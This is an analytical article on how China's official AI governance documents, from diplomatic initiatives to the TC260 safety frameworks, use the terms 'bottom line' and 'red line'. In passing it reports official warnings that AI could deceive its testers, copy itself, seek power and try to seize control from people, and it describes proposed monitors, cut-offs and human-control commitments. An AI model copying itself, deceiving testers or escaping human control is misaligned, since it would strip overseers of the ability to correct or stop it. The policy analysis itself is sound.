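# Bottom-Line and Red-Line Language in China's Official AI Governance Documents

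## What "bottom line" and "red line" mean in Chinese policy texts

Chinese officials, regulators and scientists often describe the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) with the terms "bottom line" (*dixian*, 底线) and "red line" (*hongxian*, 红线). Both terms predate AI policy and come from land management, environmental law, Communist Party thinking about risk and the politics of Hong Kong. They appear in documents with very different levels of authority, from statutes to statements signed by a group of professors. In Chinese, a red line is often a firm refusal, as both phrases suggest in English, but a bottom line more often sets a goal and leaves open who must do what to reach it.

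### The four terms

In everyday Chinese, a bottom line is the lowest condition or limit that someone will accept, such as the price below which a seller walks away. Leng (2017), in *“一國兩制”實踐中的底綫思維*, an article on Hong Kong and Macau policy, takes this meaning from a standard dictionary and adds that when someone crosses the line, whoever set it stops tolerating the conduct and may act against it. In policy texts, the bottom line is the minimum that officials must preserve or the worst outcome they must prevent. In a typical use, at an industry meeting in Qingdao, the official Ren Gang told departments at every level to hold firm "the bottom line of safe development" (守牢安全发展底线) (Guanhai, 2026). A factory manager could infer from this that accidents should be avoided, but not which practices to stop.

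"Bottom-line thinking" (*dixian siwei*, 底线思维) is the Party's phrase for planning against the worst case while pursuing the best one. Its best-known use came in January 2019, when Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, opened a seminar on the subject for provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. According to Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, he discussed risks in politics, ideology, the economy, technology, society, foreign affairs and the Party itself. He asked officials to watch for "black swans" (unforeseen shocks) and "gray rhinos" (large, obvious dangers that people ignore). He mentioned AI once, listing it with gene editing and drones among the fields where he wanted faster legislation.

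Kong (2022), in *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考*, traces bottom-line thinking to Mao Zedong's practice of basing policy on the worst possibility. By 2023 Xi had paired it with "extreme-case thinking" (*jixian siwei*, 极限思维), which Zhao (2023), in *坚持底线思维极限思维 有效防范化解重大风险*, explains as imagining extreme situations and planning responses in advance. Both are planning methods for officials, not prohibitions.

A red line is a boundary that specified conduct must not cross. According to Dialogue Earth's *China's 'ecological red lines' unlikely to protect*, the phrase entered public life in China in March 2007, when Premier Wen Jiabao promised to hold the "red line" of 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland (about 120 million hectares). Ecological red lines came later and were little more than a slogan for some years. After a Party plenum in November 2013, Dialogue Earth complained that nobody had clearly explained what they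 were. Officials then drew them on maps. By April 2023 they enclosed about 3.15 million square kilometres of land, Li (2023) reported in *More red lines drawn to protect environment*, and a developer could check whether a site lay inside.

A third noun, "line of defence" (*fangxian*, 防线), shares the character 线 ("line") with the other two and is easy to confuse with them in translation. It means safeguards to be strengthened. In its anti-corruption campaigns, for example, the Party urges officials to build up an "ideological line of defence" (思想防线) against temptation through study and warnings, and an official whose defence is weak has not necessarily done anything wrong.

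### Outcomes and acts

The clearest official statement of the difference is in China's Ecological and Environmental Code. The code came into force on 15 August 2026, as Science and Technology Daily's *Ecological and Environmental Code Comes into Force* (2026) reported. Article 67 of the code, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国生态环境法典* (2026), requires local zoning plans to give effect to the ecological-protection red line (生态保护红线), the environmental-quality bottom line (环境质量底线) and the upper line on resource use (资源利用上线). The red line marks off protected places, the bottom line sets a minimum for environmental quality, and the upper line limits consumption.

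A bottom line usually names an outcome to avoid and a red line an act not to commit, because the two are breached in different ways. A city's air quality can fall below its bottom line through thousands of lawful acts, with no single person responsible. The owner of a mine inside a protected area has crossed a red line even if the air stays clean. Article 67 also requires a list of the activities permitted in each zone, and bans production and construction that violate the list, to turn all three lines into rules companies can follow.

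Official usage does not keep to this distinction. The farmland "red line" of 2007 fixes a quantity that the country must retain, so by the definitions above it is a bottom line. In February 2017 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council (China's cabinet) issued a guideline that described the ecological red line as both a "bottom line" and a "lifeline", according to Xinhua's *China to complete drawing ecological ‘red line’ by 2020* (2017). *生态红线的实践与思考* (2014), by Zheng and Ouyang, two ecologists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, states that "a red line is also a bottom line" (红线亦即底线). When the Party theorist Xin Ming listed the Party's bottom lines in January 2019, one of them was that environmental red lines must not be breached, according to a summary by the Indian research centre CCAS.

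Translation adds to the confusion, and the best example is a speech by Xi. On 1 July 2017 he listed activities that Beijing would not accept in Hong Kong, including endangering national sovereignty and using the city for sabotage against the mainland. In the Chinese text, *在庆祝香港回归祖国20周年大会暨香港特别行政区第五届政府就职典礼上的讲话* (Xi 2017), such activities amount to "touching the bottom line" (对底线的触碰). In the official English version, *Xi's speech at meeting marking HK's 20th return anniversary* (2017), each is an act that "crosses the red line". The translator arguably had good reason to change the noun, because Xi was naming conduct that is absolutely impermissible, as a red line does. Leng likewise explains a bottom line, in this setting, as a red line that nobody may cross. He gives the example of two legislators-elect who lost their seats after they promoted Hong Kong independence while taking their oaths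 in 2016.

Translators also remove the words. The Chinese title of a speech by Zhang Xiaoming, a senior official for Hong Kong affairs, has the phrase "national security bottom line" (國家安全底線), but the English title, *When Hong Kong puts in place systematic safeguards for national security* (2020), uses "safeguards" instead. "Bottom-line thinking" is translated as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios" in Xi'an International Studies University's *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), a bilingual glossary, and as "worst-case scenario thinking" in Beijing Review (2020), a state magazine. A count of "red lines" based only on English translations will therefore be wrong, and it could be too high or too low.

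### A "bottom-line design" for AI

The academic article *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng 2025) sets out the most detailed version from within the Central Party School of bottom-line thinking as a set of rules for AI. Weng Chunlu is a doctoral student at the school, so the article is an expert's proposal and carries no Party endorsement. He worries about an AI "Chernobyl". He argues that ordinary risk control deals with a danger as it unfolds and with the harm that results. He wants to add an earlier step that examines the AI system itself and a later one that stops damage from passing to future generations. The core of his design is three devices for preventing disaster.

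- **Safety thresholds.** A threshold is the point in a system's development up to which people can still control its risks. Weng thinks a fixed threshold will be either too cautious or soon out of date, so he has developers recalibrate it continually, using data from the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents. They must justify each change to outside reviewers and show users the current safety level.
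- **Worst-case presets.** Designers are to treat a breakaway from human control as certain to happen, however unlikely it looks. They install monitoring of the system's decision logic, an ethics check that it cannot bypass, and a physical cut-off separate from the software, on the model of a circuit breaker. Makers of robots pay a deposit in proportion to the damage their machines could do, and developers remain liable for life. An extreme danger in one region could trigger a freeze on the same functions in similar systems worldwide.
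- **Redundancy.** A city that runs on AI keeps a simple offline version that can still supply water and power. For each point of risk, developers offer at least three backup schemes built on different technology, and a third party tests them.

Weng's proposal describes its mechanisms in detail but is vague about limits. It gives no figure for any threshold and names no body that could order a worldwide freeze. One of its few sorting rules puts every model that can write code on its own in the high-danger class, with monthly audits. By late 2026, that would include most general-purpose models on the market. The moving threshold matters most for the vocabulary. Weng describes his worst-case presets as an "uncrossable bottom line" (不可逾越的底线), which sounds like a red line, yet the developer keeps adjusting the threshold at which the danger begins. That may be sensible engineering, but it is very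 different from banning a named act.

### "Red line" abroad, and the word *anquan*

In the international AI debate, a red line is a specific act that an AI system must never perform, or be used to perform, whatever the benefit. Common candidates are copying itself without permission and helping someone build a biological weapon. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) uses the term in this sense when describing the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings where Chinese and foreign scientists recommended limits for frontier AI (the most capable systems) in March 2024. This sense is close to *hongxian*, but China's ecological red line is mapped and backed by a statute, while the scientists' red lines are recommendations.

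A bottom line for AI is usually a bottom line of *anquan* (安全), a word that covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "AI safety" for accidents and loss of control, in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. *Anquan* also includes cybersecurity, national security and the policing of political content. Sheehan shows that its meaning varies with the setting. For years senior leaders called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which he reads as mostly about national security and sovereign control of the technology. When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, first required *anquan* evaluations of algorithms, it was targeting content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights.

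A third case points the other way. In July 2024 a plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English. The clause follows others on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, and the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. From this context, Sheehan concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he finds the official commentaries too mixed to show which ones. The same method is right for any "*anquan* bottom line", because the neighbouring clauses are better evidence of what *anquan* means than a dictionary is.

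### Which texts carry authority

The same sentence commits China to more or less depending on who issued it. By formal legal force, the order runs as follows.

1. **Law.** The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes, the State Council issues regulations, and ministries and the CAC issue rules. These bind companies and individuals, and regulators can punish violations.
2. **Party and leaders' statements.** The Central Committee issues decisions, and Xi and other leaders give speeches and instructions. These bind officials through Party discipline and the prospect of promotion. A court would not fine a company for ignoring one.
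3. **Foreign-ministry documents.** The ministry sets out China's positions for other governments, as in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (the Initiative) and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 (the Action Plan). They create no duties for a developer in China.
4. **Technical guidance.** TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes the AI Safety Governance Frameworks under the CAC's guidance. Companies may follow them or not.
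5. **Expert statements.** Scientists and scholars sign these in their own names, as at IDAIS, and commit nobody else.

Political weight does not always follow this order, and the second rank is the hardest to place. Yan's study of the Party's internal rules, *论党内法规概念体系的构造与边界*, puts leaders' speeches and documents that state the Party's positions above or outside the whole system of those rules. Such speeches can prompt action even at the bottom of the hierarchy. Four months after Xi's 2019 speech on bottom-line thinking, with no legislature having acted in between, the Party committee of one town, Niangziguan, issued its own programme against major risks. According to the translation in CSIS's *How the CCP Governs*, the programme's stated purpose was to implement the spirit of that speech.

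Wording can also gain authority when senior leaders adopt it. In 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan regards that document as soft law from one ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. Two years later, Xi introduced the Initiative, which used nearly the same words, and Sheehan treats the principle as endorsed by the top leadership from then on. A diplomatic text introduced by Xi therefore has more political weight in China than its third place in the list suggests.

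### Five questions for any "line"

Neither the noun nor its translation determines what a passage commits anyone to, so readers need the rest of the passage to work that out. They can ask what conduct it names, whether the ban is absolute, whom it binds, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The table applies these five questions to two invented sentences.

| Question | "All parties should hold the safety bottom line." | "No developer may release an AI system that copies itself onto other computers." |
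|---|---|---|
| What conduct? | None | Releasing a self-copying system |
| Is the ban absolute? | There is no ban | Yes, with no exceptions |
| Whom does it bind? | "All parties", so nobody in particular | Developers, but not a user who later modifies a system |
| Who checks? | No one named | No one named |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The second sentence is a red line in both the Chinese and the international sense, though it does not use the term. It still leaves the last two questions unanswered, and a developer who broke the rule might face no consequences. Article 60 of the environmental code does better on these questions. It forbids people who exploit natural resources or carry out construction from damaging the environment and requires them to keep strictly to the ecological red line. Provincial governments must supervise activity inside the protected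 areas, and the code's fifth part covers legal liability.

The answers have to be read together with the rank of the text. The first sentence is vague, but if Xi spoke it, town committees might be drafting programmes within months. If a group of scientists signed the second, it would not bind any developer until a government adopted it.

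## Diplomatic texts: the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

Neither "bottom line" (底线) nor "red line" (红线) appears in the two main documents that set out China's position on AI for other governments. The foreign ministry's Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contains the character 线 ("line") once, in a clause against drawing lines by ideology (以意识形态划线). The Chinese text of the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan carried by Huanqiu does not contain the character. The English versions have neither phrase. The Chinese Consulate General in Sydney's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has "drawing ideological lines", and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has only everyday uses of "line", such as "in line with" and "guidelines".

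In November 2025, China sent a UN commission on science and technology the 2023 Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, a September 2024 plan for building AI capacity in developing countries, and the 2025 Action Plan. The Chinese texts in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) contain neither "bottom line" nor "red line", so anyone who attributes a red line to these documents is paraphrasing. The documents do make safety commitments in other words, one of which is firmer than most bottom lines.

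### Human control and the "oppose" clauses in the Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, two weeks before the British summit at which China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The fifth of its eleven proposals contains the firmest sentence on safety, which states that organisations researching and developing AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

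The word "always" allows no exceptions, which gives the clause some of the force of a red line. But human control is a condition that someone has to maintain, and the Initiative names no act that would end it. For example, nothing in the Initiative settles whether an AI agent is under human control when a company leaves it running overnight with a working shutdown command but no engineer awake. One reader could say it is because the command exists, while another could say it isn't because nobody is watching.

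*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai led by Yao (2026), raises this problem for military systems. The Chinese edition argues that declaring human control is not enough, because the control has to be credible and effective. In many systems with a nominal human supervisor, that person only gives formal approval and has very little room to intervene.

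The clause also applies to fewer people than its last few words suggest when quoted alone. It addresses "R&D entities" (研发主体), so it places no duty on a government, or on a bank that deploys someone else's model. Another proposal in the Initiative encourages countries to make AI technologies open source. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. It is hard to see how that developer could then guarantee permanent human control, and the Initiative does not address the conflict.

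China is more specific about conduct where it uses the word "oppose" (反对), which it does four times in the Initiative. It opposes:

- using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' internal affairs;
- drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development;
- using a monopoly on technology, or coercive measures imposed by one country alone, to hold back development elsewhere and cut AI supply chains;
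- stealing, tampering with, leaking or otherwise illegally collecting and using personal information.

The English version is broader than the Chinese in the first three. The English refers to "using AI technologies" to manipulate opinion, while the Chinese refers to exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势), which points to countries that lead the field. The Chinese also describes obstructing other countries and cutting supply chains as "malicious" (恶意), a word the English omits both times. Under the Chinese wording, but not the English, a government that restricts chip exports could reply that it acted from security concerns and not from malice.

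Earlier Chinese statements help to identify the target of the supply-chain clause. *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang's 2023 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a November 2022 position paper in which China denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. In July 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive clubs in pursuit of technological hegemony, which Huang takes as a reference to American controls on semiconductors. The sentences in the Initiative that come closest to naming a forbidden act thus include two complaints about a rival government's actions against China's AI industry. Even these sentences state a position ("we oppose") and do not prohibit anything.

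The Initiative's other main safety proposal is a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with "tiered and category-based management" and a rapid response to problems. In such a system, evaluators sort AI products by how much harm they could do, and regulators set stricter requirements for higher tiers. The system could include a red line if regulators banned everything in the top tier, but the Initiative doesn't define any tiers or set requirements for them. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, added more detail in Framework 1.0, which it issued in September 2024 to implement the Initiative.

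Huang thought this part was promising for cooperation because it resembled proposals from the United States, Britain and the European Union. China asks only that countries, "especially major countries", take a prudent and responsible attitude toward military AI, an area where several governments and campaign groups have sought outright bans.

### Controllability and item 10 in the Action Plan

China published the Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It has thirteen items and six guiding principles, the fourth of which is "ensuring safety and controllability" (安全可控). The phrase "human control" does not appear in the Chinese or English version.

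"Controllable" is weaker than "always under human control", because people can be able to control a system without actually controlling it at every moment. The Initiative includes both ideas, since its preamble also asks countries to keep improving the controllability of AI. The Action Plan includes only controllability. The Shanghai Declaration had already moved in this direction in 2024. It mentions "human decision-making and supervision", but only as a condition on using AI tools to prevent AI risks.

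China's UN submission of November 2025 is good evidence that it has kept its commitment to human control, though the 2023 and 2025 texts alone might suggest otherwise. The submission came four months after the Action Plan and reprinted the Initiative, including its human-control clause, so both documents are current positions.

The Action Plan's safety commitments are mostly in item 10, "Advancing the governance of AI safety". It has six sentences:

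1. Countries should assess AI risks in good time, propose targeted measures to prevent and respond to them, and build a safety governance framework with broad support.
2. They should explore tiered management, set up a system for testing and evaluating risks, share information about threats, and develop an emergency response.
3. They should improve the rules on data security and personal information, with closer management of data when developers collect it for training and when models generate output.
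4. They should invest more in research, apply secure development standards, and make AI easier to interpret, more transparent and safer.
5. They should explore ways of tracing AI services, to prevent misuse and abuse.
6. They should promote open platforms for sharing best practice, and cooperate internationally on safety.

The second sentence covers most of what a working safety regime would need. A country that found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could warn others through the threat-sharing system, and countries could then coordinate a response through the emergency mechanism. But the sentence does not specify which threats a country must report, how soon, or to whom, and it includes no test result that would trigger the emergency mechanism. The Action Plan also proposes to "explore" tiered management, which the English version of the Initiative proposed to "carry out".

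The subject in "Countries should" is a guess, because the six Chinese sentences have no grammatical subject. This is normal in Chinese policy writing, and the sentences open with verbs such as "explore" and "improve". The English translation begins each one with "We need to". This small change adds a subject and a sense of necessity that are absent from the Chinese, so someone looking for obligations would find more of them in the English text.

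Translation has also misled readers about *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. Huang noticed that the English version of the Initiative used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety", and suggested that China might be turning to more pragmatic concerns. Later texts make that reading doubtful. The Chinese word was *anquan* throughout, but the English returned to "safety" in the Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan, then to "security" in a Chinese statement of July 2026.

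Four days after publication, China's permanent representative to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Action Plan as a General Assembly document. His letter, cited here in the UN's Spanish edition, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), presented the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The request put the plan before every member state, but the Assembly does not vote on such letters and they create no duties. The Spanish text translates the safety principle as *seguridad*, a word as broad as *anquan*, and does not use the term "red line" (*línea roja*) either.

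### The strongest clauses under the five questions

The human-control clause is the Initiative's strongest on safety, and the supply-chain clause is its most specific about conduct. The Action Plan's best candidate for bottom-line or red-line language is in item 9, on public services, rather than in the safety item. There, the Action Plan calls on public bodies to regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in fields such as healthcare, education and transport, so it at least identifies who should do what.

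| Question | Initiative: AI always under human control | Initiative: no disruption of AI supply chains | Action Plan: regular safety assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct? | None; it sets a condition to maintain | Disrupting supply through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Assessing AI in public services |
| Is the ban absolute? | "Always", but no act is off limits | No; China "opposes" the conduct, and in Chinese only when it is malicious | There is no ban |
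| Whom does it bind? | R&D entities | Nobody by name; by implication, states with export controls | The public sector in every country |
| Who checks? | No one named | No one named | No one named |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The last two rows slightly understate what the Initiative asks for. Its sentence on human control also calls for technology that people can review, monitor and trace, and a later proposal calls for accountability mechanisms. An inspector could use these provisions if a government appointed one. Under the current texts, a laboratory that lost control of a model would have failed to do what China asked, but neither document would require anyone to respond.

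### The words arrive in 2026

China's hosts did use the term "bottom line" at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. On 17 July, the day Xi gave the keynote, the state broadcaster published the Chinese text of the chair's statement, 央视新闻's *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明* (2026). The seventh of its fifteen points includes the phrase 筑牢安全底线. In the English version, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), this is "secure the bottom line of security". None of the points mentions a red line in either language.

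The verb 筑牢 means to build something solidly, and in Party language it usually goes with "line of defence" (*fangxian*). A bottom line that is built is closer to a set of safeguards than to a limit on conduct. The neighbouring clauses support this reading, since they call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and then for preventing "abuse and malicious use". In this context, *anquan* seems to mean protection against serious misuse and loss of control, and not mainly the policing of political content.

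Point seven ends with the 2023 Initiative's wording that AI always remains under human control, which brings that commitment back into China's conference diplomacy. The Initiative made only R&D entities responsible for it, but they are no longer the subject. The English text assigns the duty to "we", and the Chinese text assigns it to no one in particular.

The next three points are more specific than the bottom line. Point eight calls on the world's leading AI companies to develop their technology prudently, fit large models with "necessary guardrails" (必要护栏) and deploy frontier models safely, on the grounds that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Under point nine, AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and do (行为边界), along with ways to trace their actions and warn of risks. The English version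 uses "must" here for 应当, which usually means "should". A specific behavioural boundary for agents would be a red line in substance, but the statement leaves it to others to define one. Point ten calls for international crisis management and emergency response.

On the same day, at the same conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments issued an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. The Chinese text in the Beijing News does not mention a bottom line, a red line or human control. It lists eight actions. The seventh, on safety, borrows from item 10 of the 2025 plan. Their last sentences, on open platforms and best practice, are identical, but the seventh action omits the testing system and tiered management, and its provision on sharing threat information specifically covers cybersecurity threats. The eighth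 action refers to AI that is "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信).

The purpose of the cooperation plan explains much of this. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the plan carries out Xi's instruction that AI should be an international public good and responds to UN calls to close the digital divide. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) likewise describes the plan as intended to strengthen collaboration and bridge that divide, and lists governance and ethics last among its eight areas. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as the to-do list of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Countries signed the organization's founding agreement during the conference.

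Chinese scholars have used both terms much more freely. The Fudan report, which reviews global governance since the 2025 Action Plan, calls security risks a "bottom-line issue" (底线议题) that the international community must hold to. The less often quoted rest of the sentence adds that capacity building, inclusive development and industrial applications are becoming more prominent on the agenda. Here, "bottom line" means a minimum to maintain while attention shifts to other issues.

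Yao's team also wants to draw "red lines on security issues" (划定红线). Under "bottom-line governance" (底线治理), countries would first agree on which risks are intolerable. The report lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, misjudgements by autonomous weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on power grids, financial systems and space systems. Countries would then draw red lines around these risks and use methods for tracing incidents and assigning responsibility to make the red lines a deterrent. In less sensitive fields, such as employment and privacy, countries would regulate flexibly and could take different approaches.

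This scheme is more developed than anything in the diplomatic texts, though only one of the three intolerable risks is a deliberate act, such as attacking a power grid. Misjudgement and loss of control are unintended, so red lines against them would have to forbid an earlier step, such as deploying a weapon without human approval. The report does recommend that a person be able to intervene wherever AI supports strategic decisions. The report comes from a university research centre, but a reader who saw its phrase "bottom-line issue" in a discussion of the Action Plan could easily mistake it for the plan's own wording.

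Commentary on the chair's statement can be similarly ambiguous in English. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, an article for Xinhua that August, Yao (2026) wrote that AI should have ample room to develop while "always holding the line of security and control". The English has only "the line", which could mean a bottom line or a line of defence.

### Why the Initiative and the Action Plan lack both terms

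One possible explanation is consensus drafting. Negotiators often remove words that sound like obligations, and China may have wanted texts that many governments could support. Some evidence supports this. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), an opinion article in China Daily, describes the Action Plan as "jointly initiated by China and global partners". China did have to agree on a statement with others at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese text on the CAC's website, *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (中国网信网, 2026), also avoids the terms in its passages on safe development, adoption and innovation.

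The evidence against it is better. The Initiative was China's own proposal, and Fu alone signed the letter submitting the Action Plan to the General Assembly. Chinese government departments wrote the 2026 cooperation plan without foreign co-authors and used neither term. A search for common ground also doesn't have to exclude red lines. Yao's team advises governments to lower their ambitions to a "greatest common divisor" (最大公约数), and it recommends red lines for the few dangers on which rivals might agree.

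The texts offer much more support for the view that China prioritizes development and sovereignty. Only one of the Action Plan's thirteen items is mainly about safety, while others deal with infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. In the Initiative, respect for sovereignty comes second and equal rights to develop AI come fourth, both before the testing system and human control. Huang also concluded that Beijing was using the Initiative to protect its access to AI and its sovereignty, with security as a third priority.

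This explains well why safety gets so little space, but less well why bottom-line language is absent. The 2026 chair's statement focuses just as much on development, and its first five points cover innovation, industry, open source, data and energy, yet it still includes a six-character phrase about the bottom line.

The remaining explanation is freedom of action. A government that has declared a red line may later have to obey it or explain why it did not. In an article for Xinhua, Yao argues that governance "cannot bind continually changing innovation with fixed, unchanging rules" and praises the chair's statement for its agile and tiered approach. According to the Fudan report, the major technology powers, including China and the United States, tend to avoid early legislation that would limit their own room to innovate. The Action Plan's verbs fit this explanation, since a government can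 "explore" tiered management for years without breaking a commitment.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Yao was writing about a later document, and the remark about early legislation comes from a passage on low-sensitivity fields, not on catastrophic risks. But the explanation fits the difference between the two terms. A bottom line in the Chinese sense sets a goal without forbidding an act, so China could add one in 2026 without giving up any option. A red line would have constrained China more, and the chair's statement contains none.

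## Technical guidance: the AI Safety Governance Frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses the phrase "safety bottom line" (安全底线) in two of its five opening principles. "Red line" (红线) does not appear in those principles or in the pages that follow on models, data, agents and robots, and no heading in the document contains either term in Chinese or English. The official English version of the first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), contains neither term.

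The Frameworks go much further than the diplomatic texts in describing how AI could go wrong. They cover AI help with biological weapons, models that deceive their testers, and AI that competes with people for control. Listing a danger does not necessarily mean that China has drawn a line against it, so the wording of each warning matters as much as the terms "bottom line" and "red line."

### Who drafts the Frameworks, and their legal status

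TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. Specialists from many institutions drafted the frameworks under the CAC's guidance. For 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) brought together AI institutes, research bodies and companies, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In their Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments. The announcement of 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two other contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre.

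None of the three editions is binding. China Daily (2024) reported TC260's description of Framework 1.0 as "essential technical guidance", and Geopolitechs calls it a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Sheehan and Singer compare 2.0 to the American standards agency NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also non-regulatory, though they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after issuing 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the necessary standards. Ten days after issuing 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

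The guidance can also affect companies before it becomes a standard. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agrees that Framework 3.0 is not compulsory but calls it a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use when they supervise a company. A developer who ignores a recommendation breaks no rule but may still have to explain the choice to regulators.

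Sheehan and Singer conclude that the text is mainly for a domestic audience, which matters because a document written for foreigners would be weaker evidence of policy at home. The official English translation and the calls for international cooperation suggest a foreign audience, but the CAC presented 2.0 at a domestic event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. The same reasoning applies to 3.0, which TC260 released at the opening of the 2026 cybersecurity week. If they are right, the Chinese wording is the better guide to what the drafters meant.

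### The bottom line in principles 1.1 and 1.5

Principle 1.1 has the same English title in 2024 and 2026, "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety". The English text of 1.0 first encourages innovation and an inclusive approach, then states, "We make every effort to ensure AI safety", and promises timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The Chinese text of 3.0 makes the same points in the same order, but TC260 writes 严守安全底线, "strictly hold the safety bottom line", where the English of 1.0 has "make every effort".

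The English phrase of 2024 very probably translates the same six characters. If so, the translator dropped the term "bottom line", as happened with the speech on Hong Kong, and a search of the English text alone would miss it. The translation would also change the meaning, because someone can make every effort and still fail, whereas a bottom line must hold regardless of effort.

Version 3.0 also uses the bottom line to limit official leniency. It promises "room for tolerating and correcting errors" (容错纠错空间) through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. The next sentence, which contains the bottom-line phrase, calls for timely measures against risks that harm the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security or human survival and development. Read together, the two sentences mean that officials should forgive mistakes until one of those four interests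 is in danger. This is more informative than simply calling on officials to hold the bottom line, but a company still couldn't tell from it which product or test result would be unacceptable.

The fourth interest, human survival, is an addition. The English text of 1.0 lists only the first three. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) also lists only those three in its summary of 2.0, and mentions human survival separately, in connection with trustworthy use. By 2026, human survival appeared in the same sentence as the bottom line. The list also helps clarify what *anquan* (安全) means, since this bottom line plainly covers both national security and human survival.

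The phrase appears again in principle 1.5 with a different verb, 筑牢安全底线, "build the safety bottom line solidly". The passage has nearly the same wording as the chair's statement at the Shanghai AI conference two months earlier. TC260 appears to have taken it from there, so here too the bottom line is a set of safeguards to build. TC260 adds a specific concern about agents whose behaviour goes out of control (智能体行为失控).

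The evidence for Framework 2.0 is less direct. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, describes the second edition as keeping the first's structure, including its governance principles. The term "bottom line" in principle 1.1 therefore probably appears in all three Chinese texts. The passages on weapons and human control that Sheehan and Singer quote from 2.0 contain neither "bottom line" nor "red line".

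### Weapons and loss of control in Framework 1.0

Framework 1.0 deals with weapons under the misuse of "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also mentions cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws.

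Under the main measures, developers, service providers and users should improve their ability to trace how people use AI systems, so as to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. They should also select training data strictly to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" about these weapons.

The data clause comes closer to a red line than anything else in 1.0 on catastrophic risk. It identifies a step that a developer either takes or doesn't, and it allows no exceptions. But its scope depends on the word "sensitive", which the Framework does not define. An ordinary chemistry textbook explains reactions relevant to both pesticides and nerve agents, and two careful developers could disagree about whether to leave it out. The clause is also only a recommendation, so a developer who kept the textbook would face no penalty under the Framework.

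Framework 1.0 has a single sentence on loss of control. In the official English, it states that "there is a risk" that AI will acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from people. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, paraphrases the sentence more cautiously, saying that this "could not be ruled out". The difference is small, but it matters for anyone who quotes the sentence as an official forecast, because saying that an event cannot be ruled out indicates very little about how likely it is.

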